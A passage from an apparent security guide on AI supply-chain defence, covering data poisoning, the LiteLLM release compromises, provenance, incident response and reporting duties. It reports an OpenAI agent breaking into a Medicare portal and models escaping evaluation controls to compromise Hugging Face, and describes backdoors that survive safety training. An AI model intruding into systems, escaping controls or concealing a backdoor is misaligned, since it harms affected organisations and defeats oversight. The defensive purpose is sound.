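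That is about 40,000 images. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to plant a simple backdoor in a language model, although they didn't test image models. Carlini and colleagues also described a way to poison datasets copied from Wikipedia. The copying followed a predictable schedule, so an attacker could make a malicious edit just before a page was copied, and the dataset would keep the edit even if volunteers removed it from Wikipedia minutes later.

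The $60 price was for the domains on sale at the time, so it doesn't indicate the cost today. Carlini and colleagues recommended that publishers include a hash of each item, and img2dataset, a popular program for downloading image lists, can now check hashes and discard anything that doesn't match. This protects users only if the publisher supplied hashes from the original collection. It also discards images that a website has harmlessly resized or compressed, which leaves the user with less data. Hash checking doesn't help if an item was already malicious when the publisher first collected it.

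The retailer can avoid most of the problem by storing the actual contents of any dataset it uses, with a hash for each file, and training only from that copy. It should also record who collected the data, when and how, and every later change and who made it. Version control lets staff return to an earlier copy if they discover tampering. Each dataset and model should have a named owner who decides whether to accept changes.

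Bought-in labels need separate attention. The NCSC suggests dividing a dataset so that no labeller has access to all of it. But if the retailer splits its 20,000 tickets equally among ten contractors, one dishonest contractor still controls 2,000 labels. Having a second contractor label a random tenth of each batch would probably expose widespread tampering. It would be less likely to catch someone who mislabelled only tickets that mention a particular phrase. If there were 20 such tickets, the second contractor would have about a 12% chance of seeing none of them.

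### Suppliers and volunteers

#### What a bill of materials can tell a buyer

When news of the LiteLLM attack broke, companies had to find out quickly whether they had installed either malicious version. A company that keeps a bill of materials for each product can search those records for the answer. CycloneDX's ML-BOM, the format that the NCSC recommends for machine learning, also describes models and datasets, so a company can find every model it trained on a dataset that later turns out to be poisoned. A competing standard, SPDX, has included similar entries since 2024.

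Such lists often omit the tools used to build a product. LiteLLM's customers could have had a complete list of the package's contents without knowing that its build process ran Trivy. The retailer should therefore also list the software on its own build servers and ask important suppliers what runs on theirs. For a model it queries over the internet, it can record only what the provider reveals, which may be only a name and a date.

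#### What to ask and what to put in the contract

The NCSC advises holding suppliers of models, data and labels to the same standards as suppliers of other software. In practice, the retailer could ask a model vendor:

- Which organisations supplied the training data and the base model, and who could change either?
- Who can alter the weights or the instructions that customers' requests pass through, and does it take two people?
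- Can customers stay on an exact version, and how much warning do they get before it changes?
- In what format do the weights arrive, and whose signature should customers check?
- What does the vendor keep from customers' requests, and for how long?

A data vendor should be able to explain how it found, checked and labelled a sample of 20 items that the retailer picks at random. If it can't, it probably can't trace the rest of its data either.

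The contract should require the supplier to report a suspected compromise within a fixed time, such as 24 hours. UK law gives a company 72 hours after becoming aware of a personal data breach to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. A supplier that processes such data must tell its customer "without undue delay", with no fixed number of hours. The contract's time limit should run from when the supplier first suspects a compromise, because confirmation can take weeks, and the duty to report should cover the supplier's own suppliers. The supplier should also keep reporting after the first notice, because information about the organisations exposed in March was still emerging in August.

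A notification clause shortens the time that stolen credentials work, but it doesn't reduce what an attacker can reach with them. It also doesn't apply to most open-source software, whose licences typically disclaim all liability.

#### Packages that depend on a few people

Much of that software comes from very small teams. In September 2025 an attacker tricked one maintainer into giving up their credentials and published malicious versions of chalk, debug and about a dozen other JavaScript packages, which together have more than two billion downloads a week. The attacker behind the 2024 backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression program used in many Linux systems, spent years gaining the trust of an overworked volunteer and then became a maintainer. A three-day wait offers little protection against an attack planned over that long.

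AWS attributes the attacks on chalk, debug and axios to a single group linked to North Korea, with medium confidence. In September 2026 Willison relayed a warning from the Rust programming language's security team that attackers were using fake video calls to target the owners of popular packages. The retailer can't protect these owners' laptops, but it can check how many accounts can publish each package it depends on, and whether anyone has maintained it lately. It can remove packages that save only a few lines of code, and help pay for maintenance or security reviews of those it can't do without. AWS and other organisations have jointly committed $12.5 million to defending open-source software from AI-driven attacks, which is small given how much of the economy uses that software.

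Money and full-time staff don't guarantee a secure release process either. LiteLLM has a company behind it and rebuilt its release process after March, but *Contained* (Dholakia, Jaffer and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that attackers compromised that process again on 21 October 2026.

### Which control stops which attack

| Control | Attacks it stops | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact version with hash | A new malicious release; a file swapped after approval | A version that was malicious when approved |
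| Full commit hash | Moved version tags; a reused name on a model hub | The same |
| Three-day wait | Malicious releases that others expose within three days | Dormant malware; moved tags; malware in an urgent fix |
| Comparing package with source | An upload that bypasses the source code, as at LiteLLM | Malware in the source code |
| Isolated test | Malware that acts as soon as it is installed or loaded | Malware that recognises a test machine or waits |
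| Internal store as the only source | Hand-typed installs; package names that an AI model invented | Anything malicious already in the store |
| Safetensors | Code that runs when weights load | Backdoors in the weights; separate Python files |
| Signature from a named publisher | Replacement or imitation by an outsider | An attacker with the publisher's signing identity |
| Stored dataset with hashes | Changes after collection, such as through expired domains | Poison present at collection |
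| Bill of materials | None, but it speeds up the search for affected products | Tools and suppliers missing from the list |
| Notification clause | None, but it allows an earlier response | A supplier that hasn't noticed the attack |

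## Protecting the process that builds and publishes releases

Several of the retailer's intake checks rely on the publisher. If an attacker controls the process that turns source code into a release, a malicious release can arrive with the right name, a matching hash and a valid signature. This happened at LiteLLM on 21 October 2026.

### What a signature and a provenance record prove

Many publishers build their releases on a hosted service such as GitHub, where a workflow (a file of commands) fetches the source code, builds the package and uploads it. A signature on the package shows that somebody with the signing key approved those exact bytes, but not how they were built. A provenance record fills some of that gap by listing the package's hash, the workflow that built it and, ideally, the repository and commit that the source came from.

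An attacker who steals an upload token and publishes a package from a laptop can't produce a provenance record from the build service, so a user who requires one will reject the package. But if the attacker gets the genuine workflow to build malicious source code, the record will be accurate, because it proves which process built the package but not that the source was safe. The user can still detect the attack by comparing the source listed in the record with the expected one.

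SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework from the Open Source Security Foundation, grades how hard these records are to forge. Each build level includes the ones below it:

- **Level 1:** The publisher provides a record of how it built the package. This helps to catch mistakes, but an attacker could write a false record.
- **Level 2:** A hosted build service creates and signs the record, so an attacker can't simply write one.
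- **Level 3:** The service also isolates builds from each other and keeps its signing key away from the build's own commands. A malicious build step then can't falsify the record.

A package built from a stranger's repository could meet SLSA's Build Level 3. SLSA has separate levels for source code, and the highest requires a second person to review each change.

### Short-lived tokens and reproducible builds

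A publisher can avoid storing an upload token by using PyPI's Trusted Publishing:

1. The publisher tells PyPI which workflow, in which repository, may upload the package.
2. When that workflow runs, GitHub gives it a signed statement of its identity.
3. PyPI checks the statement and returns a token that expires after 15 minutes.
4. The workflow uses the token to upload the package.

A compromised build tool then has no permanent upload token to steal. But anyone who can change and start the workflow can still publish a package, much as the Binance attackers used the signing service without taking its keys.

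A build is reproducible if anyone who repeats it with the same source and tools gets an identical file. An independent party can then check a release by rebuilding it and comparing hashes. Nobody has to understand the file, so this works even for compiled code, which is hard to read. Making a build reproducible takes some work, since many builds include the current time or depend on the order in which a disk lists its files. The person rebuilding must also start from the repository they expect, because if they copy a malicious repository's address from the provenance record, the hashes will match and the check will miss the attack.

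### The LiteLLM compromise of October 2026

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) gives the maintainers' account of the attack. *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (The Hacker News, 2026) adds exact times, all in UTC.

1. **27 May:** Someone at LiteLLM added a configuration file to a public repository. It contained the master key to the company's Agent Platform, an experimental tool for running coding agents. Staff soon noticed, overwrote the commit and identified the exposed keys as needing revocation, but nobody revoked the master key.
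2. **10 October:** An attacker used that key to enter the platform and copied the GitHub token that its agents used to propose code changes. The token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, and nobody had limited what it could do. It gave the attacker owner-level access to every repository, and GitHub didn't ask for a second factor even for sensitive actions.
3. **10 October, 22:11:** The attacker added commits to temporary branches (separate lines of development) in internal repositories. These commits ran workflows that sent out the build system's secrets, including the GitHub tokens of two engineers. The attacker deleted the records of both runs within minutes.
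4. **21 October, 10:08 to 11:08:** The attacker wanted the release process to fetch its source code from "Berri-AI/litellm" instead of the genuine "BerriAI/litellm". An attempt to get this change approved had failed, so the attacker used the owner's token to override the repository's restrictions.
5. **21 October, 11:39 to 11:46:** The attacker started a release with one engineer's token and approved it with the other's. LiteLLM's own process built, signed and published a malicious version 1.107.0, first on PyPI and then as Docker images.
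6. **21 October, 11:53 to 14:20:** The attacker deleted the release records. At 12:06 Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security company Upwind, reported the attack. LiteLLM's staff learned of the release shortly before 13:00, and PyPI quarantined it at 13:23. The Docker images remained available until 14:20 because staff first had to wake the people who could remove them.

*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) cites the security company Wiz's count of about 49,000 downloads of the malicious version. As in March, this is not a count of victims. The malicious version was on PyPI for about 103 minutes. At the install rate PyPI used for March, LiteLLM would have had about 175,000 installs in that time, of which 28% would have been the malicious version, compared with 46% in March. The lower share may mean that more users now pin versions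 or wait before updating, but the normal install rate may also have changed since March.

Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models the accounts could use. Martin reported on 26 October that no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach linked to the release.

### Why the hardening after March did not prevent it

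In March, attackers used a compromised scanner to steal LiteLLM's permanent publishing token. Dholakia describes the company's response in *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM*. LiteLLM moved scans and tests into isolated environments, put releases in a separate repository and adopted Trusted Publishing. It also signed its Docker images and made their version tags unchangeable.

These measures make it harder to steal a release credential or publish outside the official process. But in October the attacker used the official process, so Trusted Publishing accepted the upload and the images had valid signatures. Unchangeable version tags protect old releases, but a publisher must be able to move a tag such as "latest". During the cleanup, LiteLLM had to remove the "latest" tag or point it back to a clean image.

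The separate release repository had strict approval rules, which blocked the change to the source address until the attacker overrode them. Jensen and Wang call this the noisier approach. But nobody stopped the release in the 92 minutes between the start of that work and publication. This was between three and five in the morning California time, which LiteLLM uses in its account.

LiteLLM normally required releases to be approved by a special account locked to a physical device in its office. That week it had relaxed the rule to allow more frequent releases and fixes to older versions, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. Jensen and Wang say the attacker could have removed the office rule anyway with the owner's token, and probably used the engineers' tokens to attract less attention. The attack would therefore probably have been possible without the exception, though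 the exception made it less noticeable.

A later account of the LiteLLM attack shows that the owner's token gave access to both engineers' tokens and could override both the repository's restrictions and the release approval rule. These controls were therefore not independent, although LiteLLM's first notice said that the attacker had to compromise "multiple independent security controls". This was a common-cause failure, like that of the two approvers who keep their backup credentials in one folder.

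### Which controls would have broken the chain

For each stage of the attack, the table separates controls that would have stopped the attacker from those that would only have alerted someone or forced the attacker to act more visibly.

| Link | Control that would have broken it | Cost | Control that would only have made noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key in a public file | Reject commits that contain secrets | False alarms; the check may miss unusual keys | Warning after publication |
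| Key still valid in October | Revoke it and confirm that it no longer works | Minutes of work and a brief interruption | Alert about a login from a new address |
| Owner's token on the agent platform | Service account limited to proposing changes in chosen repositories | Setup, and an update for each new repository | Alert about unusual activity by the owner |
| Engineers' tokens in the build system | Keep personal tokens out of it | Separate accounts for automated jobs | Alert about deleted run records |
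| Release process pointed at another repository | Put the release repository under a different owner | More accounts, and fewer people able to repair a release | Branch protection that the first owner can override |
| Two stolen tokens used to start and approve the release | Approval from a physical device, enforced outside the owner's control | Someone has to be at the device | The same approval as an ordinary GitHub setting |
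| Malicious package built and signed | Independent rebuild from the expected repository before publication | Reproducible builds and a second build system | Provenance record that nobody checks automatically |

Revoking the master key would have been the easiest remedy. The key stayed valid for the 136 days between its exposure and the attack, so an automatic 90-day expiry would also have blocked this use of it. Overwriting the commit did not solve the problem, because anyone who had already copied the file still had the key.

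Limiting the agent platform's token also takes little work, but may not be enough to protect the engineers' tokens. An agent normally has to put its code on a branch before it can propose a change. If the build system runs code from unreviewed branches with access to secrets, an agent with a limited token can still obtain the engineers' tokens. The publisher should also withhold secrets from those branches. A rule alone wouldn't have stopped someone with the owner's token, who could change it, but changing the rule wouldn't expose personal tokens if the build system didn't hold them.

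These fixes address the route the attacker took. Somebody could also steal an owner's token from a laptop, and then the agent platform's permissions would make no difference. A publisher that assumes breach therefore needs at least one barrier that the organisation's owner can't remove.

Moving the release repository to a separate GitHub organisation can provide that barrier, but only if the new organisation has a different owner. The kind of token stolen here carries its user's permissions, so one theft could expose both organisations if the same person owned them. The publisher also needs to protect its PyPI account, because an attacker with that account could authorise a different workflow.

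Noisy controls are more useful if they also cause a delay. For example, a system outside the organisation could block publication for 24 hours after any change to the release workflow or its protections. That would have given LiteLLM's staff until the next day to notice the new source address. But the company would also have had to wait a day after every legitimate repair to its release process, which would be hard to accept if a broken process were holding up an urgent fix.

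### What LiteLLM changed afterwards

On 30 October LiteLLM published *What we are changing after October 21*, which discusses the failure of the earlier hardening and its plans to prevent another attack. LiteLLM's notices and release notes list several changes to how it signs and distributes software.

LiteLLM had signed all its images with one stored key, which users could fetch from a fixed commit, according to the release notes for *pypi litellm 1.86.1*. It replaced the key on 23 October and a week later added the new key's fingerprint, a short value that identifies it, to its incident notice. Users need some such way to check a replacement, because an attacker who controls a repository could also announce a new key there. Ideally, the fingerprint would also appear somewhere the repository's owner can't edit.

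By 15 November LiteLLM had replaced its stored signing key with keyless signing, starting with version 1.111.0-dev.3. In this method, the release workflow proves its identity to a certificate authority and receives a certificate valid for a few minutes. The workflow then signs the image, and a public log records the signature. There is no permanent key for an attacker to copy and use elsewhere, and deleting GitHub's run records, as the October attacker did, wouldn't remove the log entry.

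Keyless signing on its own probably wouldn't have stopped the October attack. The verification command in Releasebot's *liteLLM Release Notes* (2026) checks that the signature came from the release workflow on the main branch of a LiteLLM repository called project-releaser. If an attacker changed the source address on that branch, the signature would still pass. A useful provenance record would also have to include the source that the workflow fetched. For version 1.107.0, it might have looked like this:

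```
package:   litellm 1.107.0, sha256 <hash>
workflow:  BerriAI/project-releaser, release.yml, main branch
source:    Berri-AI/litellm
```

A person could easily miss the extra hyphen, so software should compare the address with a fixed value. The build service may not record this address automatically, because it started the workflow in one repository and the workflow then fetched the code from another. LiteLLM separated releases from source code to protect credentials, but this makes it more important to record the source explicitly.

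On 12 November LiteLLM opened a private registry that gives organisations fixes for the most severe flaws before their public release. According to LiteLLM, public patches can show attackers how to exploit a flaw before users have upgraded. The registry gives its users more time to install a fix, but fewer outsiders can examine the early releases. In October an outside researcher reported the malicious release 26 minutes after it appeared on PyPI, before LiteLLM's own staff had noticed it. Customers of the registry should therefore ask who independently checks its packages.

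On 2 November, LiteLLM also announced changes to its release schedule and a trial of a long-term support version. Such versions usually receive fixes but no new features, so they may suit customers who would rather check fewer changes. A less hurried schedule could also reduce the pressure to relax approval rules.

### Publishing model weights

The retailer has a release process too, because every month it sends newly trained weights to the machines that answer customers. An attacker could repeat the October attack by changing the address of the base model or dataset in the training job's settings. The training code would be unchanged, and the provenance record would correctly show that the retailer's own job had produced the weights.

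The record should therefore include the hashes of the base weights, dataset, training code and settings, as well as the finished weights. The release account can compare the input hashes with a list that staff approved before training, and block the release if any differ. The training team's administrator must not be able to edit that list alone. Someone has to approve a new dataset hash every month, and that approval doesn't prove the tickets haven't been poisoned.

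The evaluation zone should also sign its test results together with the hash of the weights it tested. The release account can then reject any file with a different hash. Otherwise an attacker could let clean weights pass the tests and swap in a backdoored file just before release.

Rebuilding is harder for weights than for ordinary software. Computers round the results of their calculations, so the order of additions can change the answer. If a computer keeps three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 and then adding 0.4 again gives 100, because 100.4 rounds to 100 each time. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. Specialised chips may add numbers in a different order on each run, so two untampered training runs can produce different weights and hashes. Engineers can often force a fixed order, but this may slow training and usually requires the same hardware and software.

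Repeating the whole run also roughly doubles the cost of computing. That may be acceptable for the retailer's small monthly job, but not for a model that costs tens of millions of dollars to train. A cheaper option is to save the weights at regular intervals and repeat a random sample of the segments between them. If an attacker tampered with *m* of *n* segments and the checker repeats *r*, the chance of choosing at least one bad segment is

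1 − C(*n* − *m*, *r*) / C(*n*, *r*),

where C(*n*, *r*) is the number of ways to choose *r* segments from *n*. With 100 segments, repeating five gives a 42% chance of choosing at least one of ten bad segments, but only a 5% chance if there is just one. The checker may also have to tolerate small numerical differences, which could hide subtle tampering.

If a trainer chose the random numbers dishonestly, as in one of the attacks Goldwasser and colleagues describe, a checker who repeated the training exactly, using the same numbers, would not detect it. The trainer and checker would need to agree beforehand on a source of randomness that the trainer can't influence.

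The steps after training are much easier to check. Converting weights to a smaller number format and packaging them as safetensors can give identical results each time if engineers keep the software and settings the same. The retailer can run these steps on two separately administered machines and release the file only if the hashes match. This would catch a file swapped during packaging, for little more than the cost of a second machine.

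A publisher of model weights can't expect outsiders to detect a bad release as quickly as Machluf did, because a dormant backdoor is harder to spot than malware that steals credentials. Recalling the model would not remove copies that users had already downloaded.

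## Responding to a compromise and restoring the system

LiteLLM's staff learned of the malicious October release more than an hour after it appeared, and had to decide which accounts they could still trust before they knew how the attacker got in. A team that assumes some components are compromised can make many of these decisions in advance.

### The order of the response

Suppose the retailer discovers that its AI gateway is running malware. It could respond in this order:

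1. **Notice.** Staff record when and how they found out, since legal deadlines often run from that moment.
2. **Contain.** They cut the gateway's network connections but leave the machine on, because switching it off would erase the contents of its memory. They copy the memory and disk as evidence.
3. **Decide what to presume stolen.** They list every credential the gateway could read since the earliest date the malware might have been there.
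4. **Replace secrets.** Working from a clean computer, they revoke the listed credentials, confirm that the old ones no longer work, and create new ones.
5. **Rebuild.** They set up a new machine from a copy made before that earliest date, check its hash, and only then install the new credentials.
6. **Verify.** They test the new gateway and watch its traffic before giving it all the work again.
7. **Disclose.** They send a full account to everyone affected, following up the short warnings they sent earlier.

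If an engineer installs new keys on the infected gateway, the malware can copy them just as it copied the old ones. The retailer would then believe it was safe while the attacker held working keys. The computer that creates the keys must be clean for the same reason.

In the fourth step, staff should start with the accounts that can issue or reset other credentials. If they replace the gateway's keys but leave the attacker with an administrator's account, the attacker can issue another set.

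The third step should err on the side of listing too much. As Jensen and Wang describe, LiteLLM locked its public registries and removed every member from its GitHub organisation except one account that it was confident the attacker hadn't touched. It then presumed that every token, key and authenticator was stolen, and began revoking the tokens for every internal system and outside supplier, including many that the attacker had probably never seen. Some of the beliefs in its early status updates later proved wrong, so a shorter list based on them might have missed stolen credentials. Trivy's maintainers missed some credentials in March, and the attackers used them to get back in.

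Some losses can't be reversed this way, such as the Binance attackers' knowledge of who worked on the wallets.

Disclosure comes last in the list only because a full account takes time. If customers need to change a password or remove a package, staff should send them a short warning as soon as they know this, and mark any statements in it that are uncertain.

### What detection can rest on

The NCSC warns that a model can't be relied on to detect a rise in its own error rate, so evidence of the rise has to come from outside the model.

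An independent check of the model's answers can reveal some compromises. Suppose the support assistant quotes a delivery date in 500 replies a day, and ordinary software compares each date with the order database. If 2% of the dates are normally wrong, the check finds about ten mismatches a day. An alarm set at 20 would go off by chance about once a year. If the error rate doubled, it would go off on about half of all days. But a backdoor that corrupted one reply in 1,000 would add only one mismatch every two days, which nobody would notice.

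The retailer can also test the model by sending in made-up customer emails whose correct answers it knows. If a damaged model gets 10% of such emails wrong, sending ten a day has a 65% chance of exposing it on the first day and a 96% chance within three days. The emails should resemble real ones, or whoever controls the model could have it treat them differently. Like any behavioural test, they reveal a backdoor only if they contain its trigger.

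Unusual access can expose an attacker who does not change the model's answers. Staff can put a fake key in the log store. No component has any reason to use it, so any attempt to do so means someone has been reading the logs. The use of real keys needs monitoring too. Jensen and Wang found that the October attacker was mainly looking for keys to AI model providers, so a sudden rise in the retailer's model bill could be an early sign of theft.

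Monitoring outgoing traffic can help detect data theft because an attacker has to send the stolen data out of the system. The gateway should contact only a few known addresses, so software can flag connections to any other address. This check would have caught the March malware even though it used a lookalike address.

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving each alert a predefined response, such as halting a release, exposing fewer users to it, switching to a fallback or returning to the previous version. It also recommends adding independent measurements, because monitors written from the same requirements as the software may share its omissions. In the retailer's case, the delivery-date check should read the order database directly rather than through the gateway.

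### Releasing the repaired version in stages

A staged release exposes a few users to a new version and adds more as evidence accumulates. Krentsel and colleagues advise treating software written by AI agents as possibly compromised until independent evidence shows otherwise, and they describe four stages:

1. Replay old requests or simulate new ones.
2. Run the new version beside the current one on copies of live requests, without sending its answers to anyone.
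3. Release it to a small group of users.
4. Extend it gradually to everyone, with automatic health checks and a tested way back.

Suppose the repaired assistant gives one customer in 50 a wrong answer, and staff review the results once a day. A full release would mislead about 24 customers before the first review. A release to 5% of customers would mislead about one, but staff would take longer to detect the problem. They need 149 answers for a 95% chance that at least one is wrong, which takes two and a half days at 60 answers a day.

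The team should write down in advance which results will stop the release, because people under pressure to restore a service tend to explain away bad results. Staged release is good at catching faults that affect many users, but it gives little protection against a dormant backdoor, since an attacker can wait until everyone has the new version before using the trigger.

### Repairing a model that learned from bad data

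Replacing a stolen key or a tampered library removes it from the system. Poisoned training data is harder to deal with because deleting it doesn't remove its effects from the model's weights.

#### Finding the affected models

The retailer first needs to know which models learned from the bad data. If it has kept dataset hashes in each model's provenance record, it can search those records for the bad dataset's hash. It must then also find every model fine-tuned from an affected model or trained on an affected model's output. Reading that output may not reveal a problem, as in Clarke and colleagues' experiment, where number lists containing no German passed on a habit of answering in German. The retailer's ticket archive contains the assistant's own replies, so a poisoned assistant can contaminate later training data without further action by the attacker.

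#### An example with monthly checkpoints

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights. On the first of each month, the retailer's fine-tuning job trains the current weights on the previous month's checked tickets and saves a new checkpoint. On 20 August, staff discover that someone used a stolen login to insert poisoned tickets on 14 March. The 1 March checkpoint predates the poison, but the five from April to August are all suspect because the April one was trained on March's tickets and each later one continued from the one before.

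Suppose each month's training run costs £400 in computing. Staff paid £20 an hour can recheck the month's 1,000 tickets at one a minute, which costs about £333. Redoing five months therefore costs 5 × (£400 + £333) ≈ £3,667.

| Option | Cost | Time needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll back to the 1 March weights | Almost nothing | An hour | Loses what the model learned from five months of tickets |
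| Retrain from the 1 March weights | £3,667 | Just over a week, with two people checking | Keeps any poison that staff miss |
| Train the August weights further on clean tickets | £400 | A day | The backdoor may survive |

The retailer should roll back as soon as staff have checked that the old weights still work with the current tools and don't bring back a fault that a later version fixed. It should then retrain while the old model handles the work. To reduce the chance of keeping hidden poisoned data, it should drop every ticket the stolen login touched, however harmless it looks, and have the clean model rewrite any replies the suspect weights produced.

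Rolling back to just before the first known poisoned ticket may not be enough. If the attacker stole the login on 20 January, there may be older, undiscovered poison, and the last safe checkpoint is from 1 January. Going back that far costs £1,467 because two more months must be redone. A backdoored model could cost the retailer £170,000. If a remaining backdoor would certainly cause that loss, the extra work is worthwhile whenever the chance of earlier poison exceeds 0.9%.

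Large training runs can be much more expensive to repair. Suppose a developer spends £10 million on a 100-day run, saves a checkpoint every ten days, and finds that poisoned documents entered on day 62. Resuming from day 60 would mean repeating 40 days of training, which would cost £4 million. But developers commonly shuffle their data before training, so poisoned documents that were in the collection from the start would be spread through the whole run, and there might be no clean checkpoint worth returning to. A developer who had recorded which documents were used on each day could check whether there was one.

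The retailer should keep a sealed copy of the suspect weights where nobody can deploy it by mistake. The NCSC advises organisations to consider whether they will later need logs, weights or training data to explain decisions based on a model's output. Customers who received false answers in May could well ask for an explanation in November.

#### Why further training may not remove a backdoor

The last option in the table, training the suspect model further, has a poor record. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. This backdoor survived the standard safety training of the time, including fine-tuning on good examples and reinforcement learning, and was most persistent in the largest models. Training against prompts that provoked bad behaviour taught some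 models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which hid the backdoor from testers without removing it.

Those researchers built the backdoors deliberately, so the study doesn't show how long an ordinary poisoned behaviour would last. Later results are mixed. Further training on clean text slowly weakened Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor, but in Clarke and colleagues' study, clean examples strengthened the hidden behaviour. Those examples were mixed in from the start rather than used to clean a finished model, but the result is still a reason not to leave the poison in the dataset and try to dilute it.

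Staff who don't know the trigger also can't tell whether further training has removed the backdoor, because the model gives the same results on normal inputs either way. An incident can provide examples of triggered inputs, which defenders need to work out the trigger, according to Kaneko's proof. The retailer could then block such inputs while it retrains, and use them to test the new weights.

### Running the service without the model

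A team that can't manage without its model will be reluctant to switch it off. The retailer therefore needs a fallback mode, a simpler way of working that doesn't depend on any suspect component. Changing to another model provider wouldn't help if requests still passed through the compromised gateway.

For customer support, the fallback could be a web form that looks up orders with ordinary code, searchable help pages and a queue for staff. If the form and help pages deal with 60% of the 1,200 daily emails, 480 remain. Five people who each answer 60 a day can handle 300, so the backlog grows by 180 a day and reaches 540 after three days. The retailer can decide beforehand which messages staff should answer first, such as reports of fraud. For invoices, staff would make payments themselves using the supplier register.

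The switch should be outside the gateway, and whoever is on duty should be able to use it without asking a manager. A false alarm would slow the service for a few hours, but waiting for permission could leave an attacker free to act for the rest of the night.

Rehearsals show whether these measures work. The retailer could start by turning the model off for an hour on a quiet morning, then try a busy afternoon and finally a weekend night. Each time, staff would measure how long the switch took and how fast the backlog grew. They should also restore a checkpoint and rebuild the gateway from its stored copy, because a backup that nobody has restored may be incomplete. Krentsel and colleagues recommend deliberately causing faults to test containment and recovery before releasing a new version. They add that automation can deprive people of the routine practice they need to handle difficult cases,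 which is another reason for support staff to keep answering some emails themselves.

Having an incident response plan is weak evidence of readiness. In figures the Australian National Audit Office published in 2024, 82% of the government entities covered said they had one. GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024) reports that the same audit examined two agencies closely and found neither well placed to ensure business continuity or disaster recovery after a major breach. One of them was Services Australia, which runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

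### The Medicare breach and who found out when

On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent broke into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data, and Services Australia had to respond. The agent had been researching medical spending without the safeguards that public models usually have. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages tabled in parliament.

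| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it, made by 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to Services Australia on 10 September | At least 29 days |
| From the email to the moment Services Australia's staff saw it | About 35 hours |
| From the email to the prime minister's office and national cyber officials learning of the breach | Nine days |

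OpenAI found the breach by retrospectively reviewing what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". A live alarm on its agents' outgoing traffic might have caught it in June.

The second interval is harder to excuse because OpenAI already knew about the breach. According to its email, the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password. The email also said OpenAI had found no evidence that the model accessed patient records, personal information or credentials, which made the incident less serious. But anyone else who found the flaw could have used it during those 29 days, and Services Australia couldn't repair it because it didn't know about it.

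OpenAI sent the warning at 2:42 a.m. to an inbox for tips from the public. Staff found it during a daily sweep the next afternoon and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. Phoning the agency's security team and then requesting acknowledgement would probably have saved more than a day. Organisations that receive such reports can also make themselves easier to warn. The retailer, for example, could send a test report to its own security address on a Saturday night and time the response.

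Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, reports the government's anger at the delay. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, apologises for both the unauthorised access and the company's response. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* judged both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also criticised the government, whose procedures suited malicious attacks but not this kind of incident. Officials were slow to consider the breach's wider implications because they weren't sure how novel it was.

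Most response plans don't cover the situation OpenAI faced here, where it was the source of the breach rather than the victim. A company that runs agents needs a procedure for warning strangers whose systems its agents have entered, and logs that let it discover these intrusions quickly.

On 16 September, OpenAI announced voluntary deadlines for publishing incidents. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company will publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases involving third parties generally go on a slower track, for which Fried and Sabin give no number of days. The Medicare breach involved a third party, so these deadlines might not have shortened the delay much. OpenAI may issue an initial notice before it finishes investigating, but a private warning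 to the affected organisation should not have to wait for either publication track.

### Reporting duties in late 2026

No single law covers all these incidents. A company may have to report the same event under several rules, depending on what it makes and what went wrong. The main ones, besides the UK data protection rules, include:

| Law | Who must report | What | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
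| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | Without undue delay |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation | Organisations responsible for personal data | Personal data breaches, unless they are unlikely to put anyone at risk | 72 hours |
| EU NIS2 Directive | Mostly medium and large organisations in listed sectors, such as energy and health | Significant incidents | Warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 |
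| EU Cyber Resilience Act, from 11 September 2026 | Makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU | Exploited flaws and severe security incidents | Warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 |
| California's frontier AI law (SB 53) | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Australia's Cyber Security Act | Larger businesses and some critical infrastructure operators | Ransomware payments | 72 hours |

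The AI Act's reporting duty for model providers is more than a year old, but it is enforceable only from 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). A voluntary code of practice adds reporting deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

These deadlines apply only to serious incidents. The Act defines these by their results, such as death, serious damage to property or a lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, so an agent that breaks into a system but does little damage may not trigger them. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models under evaluation had escaped their controls and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that this incident was reportable but that future ones may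 not be. California's definition also focuses on physical harm and catastrophic risk, and the Medicare breach probably would not have met it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the European Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, so regulators may seek information even where the duty to report is unclear.

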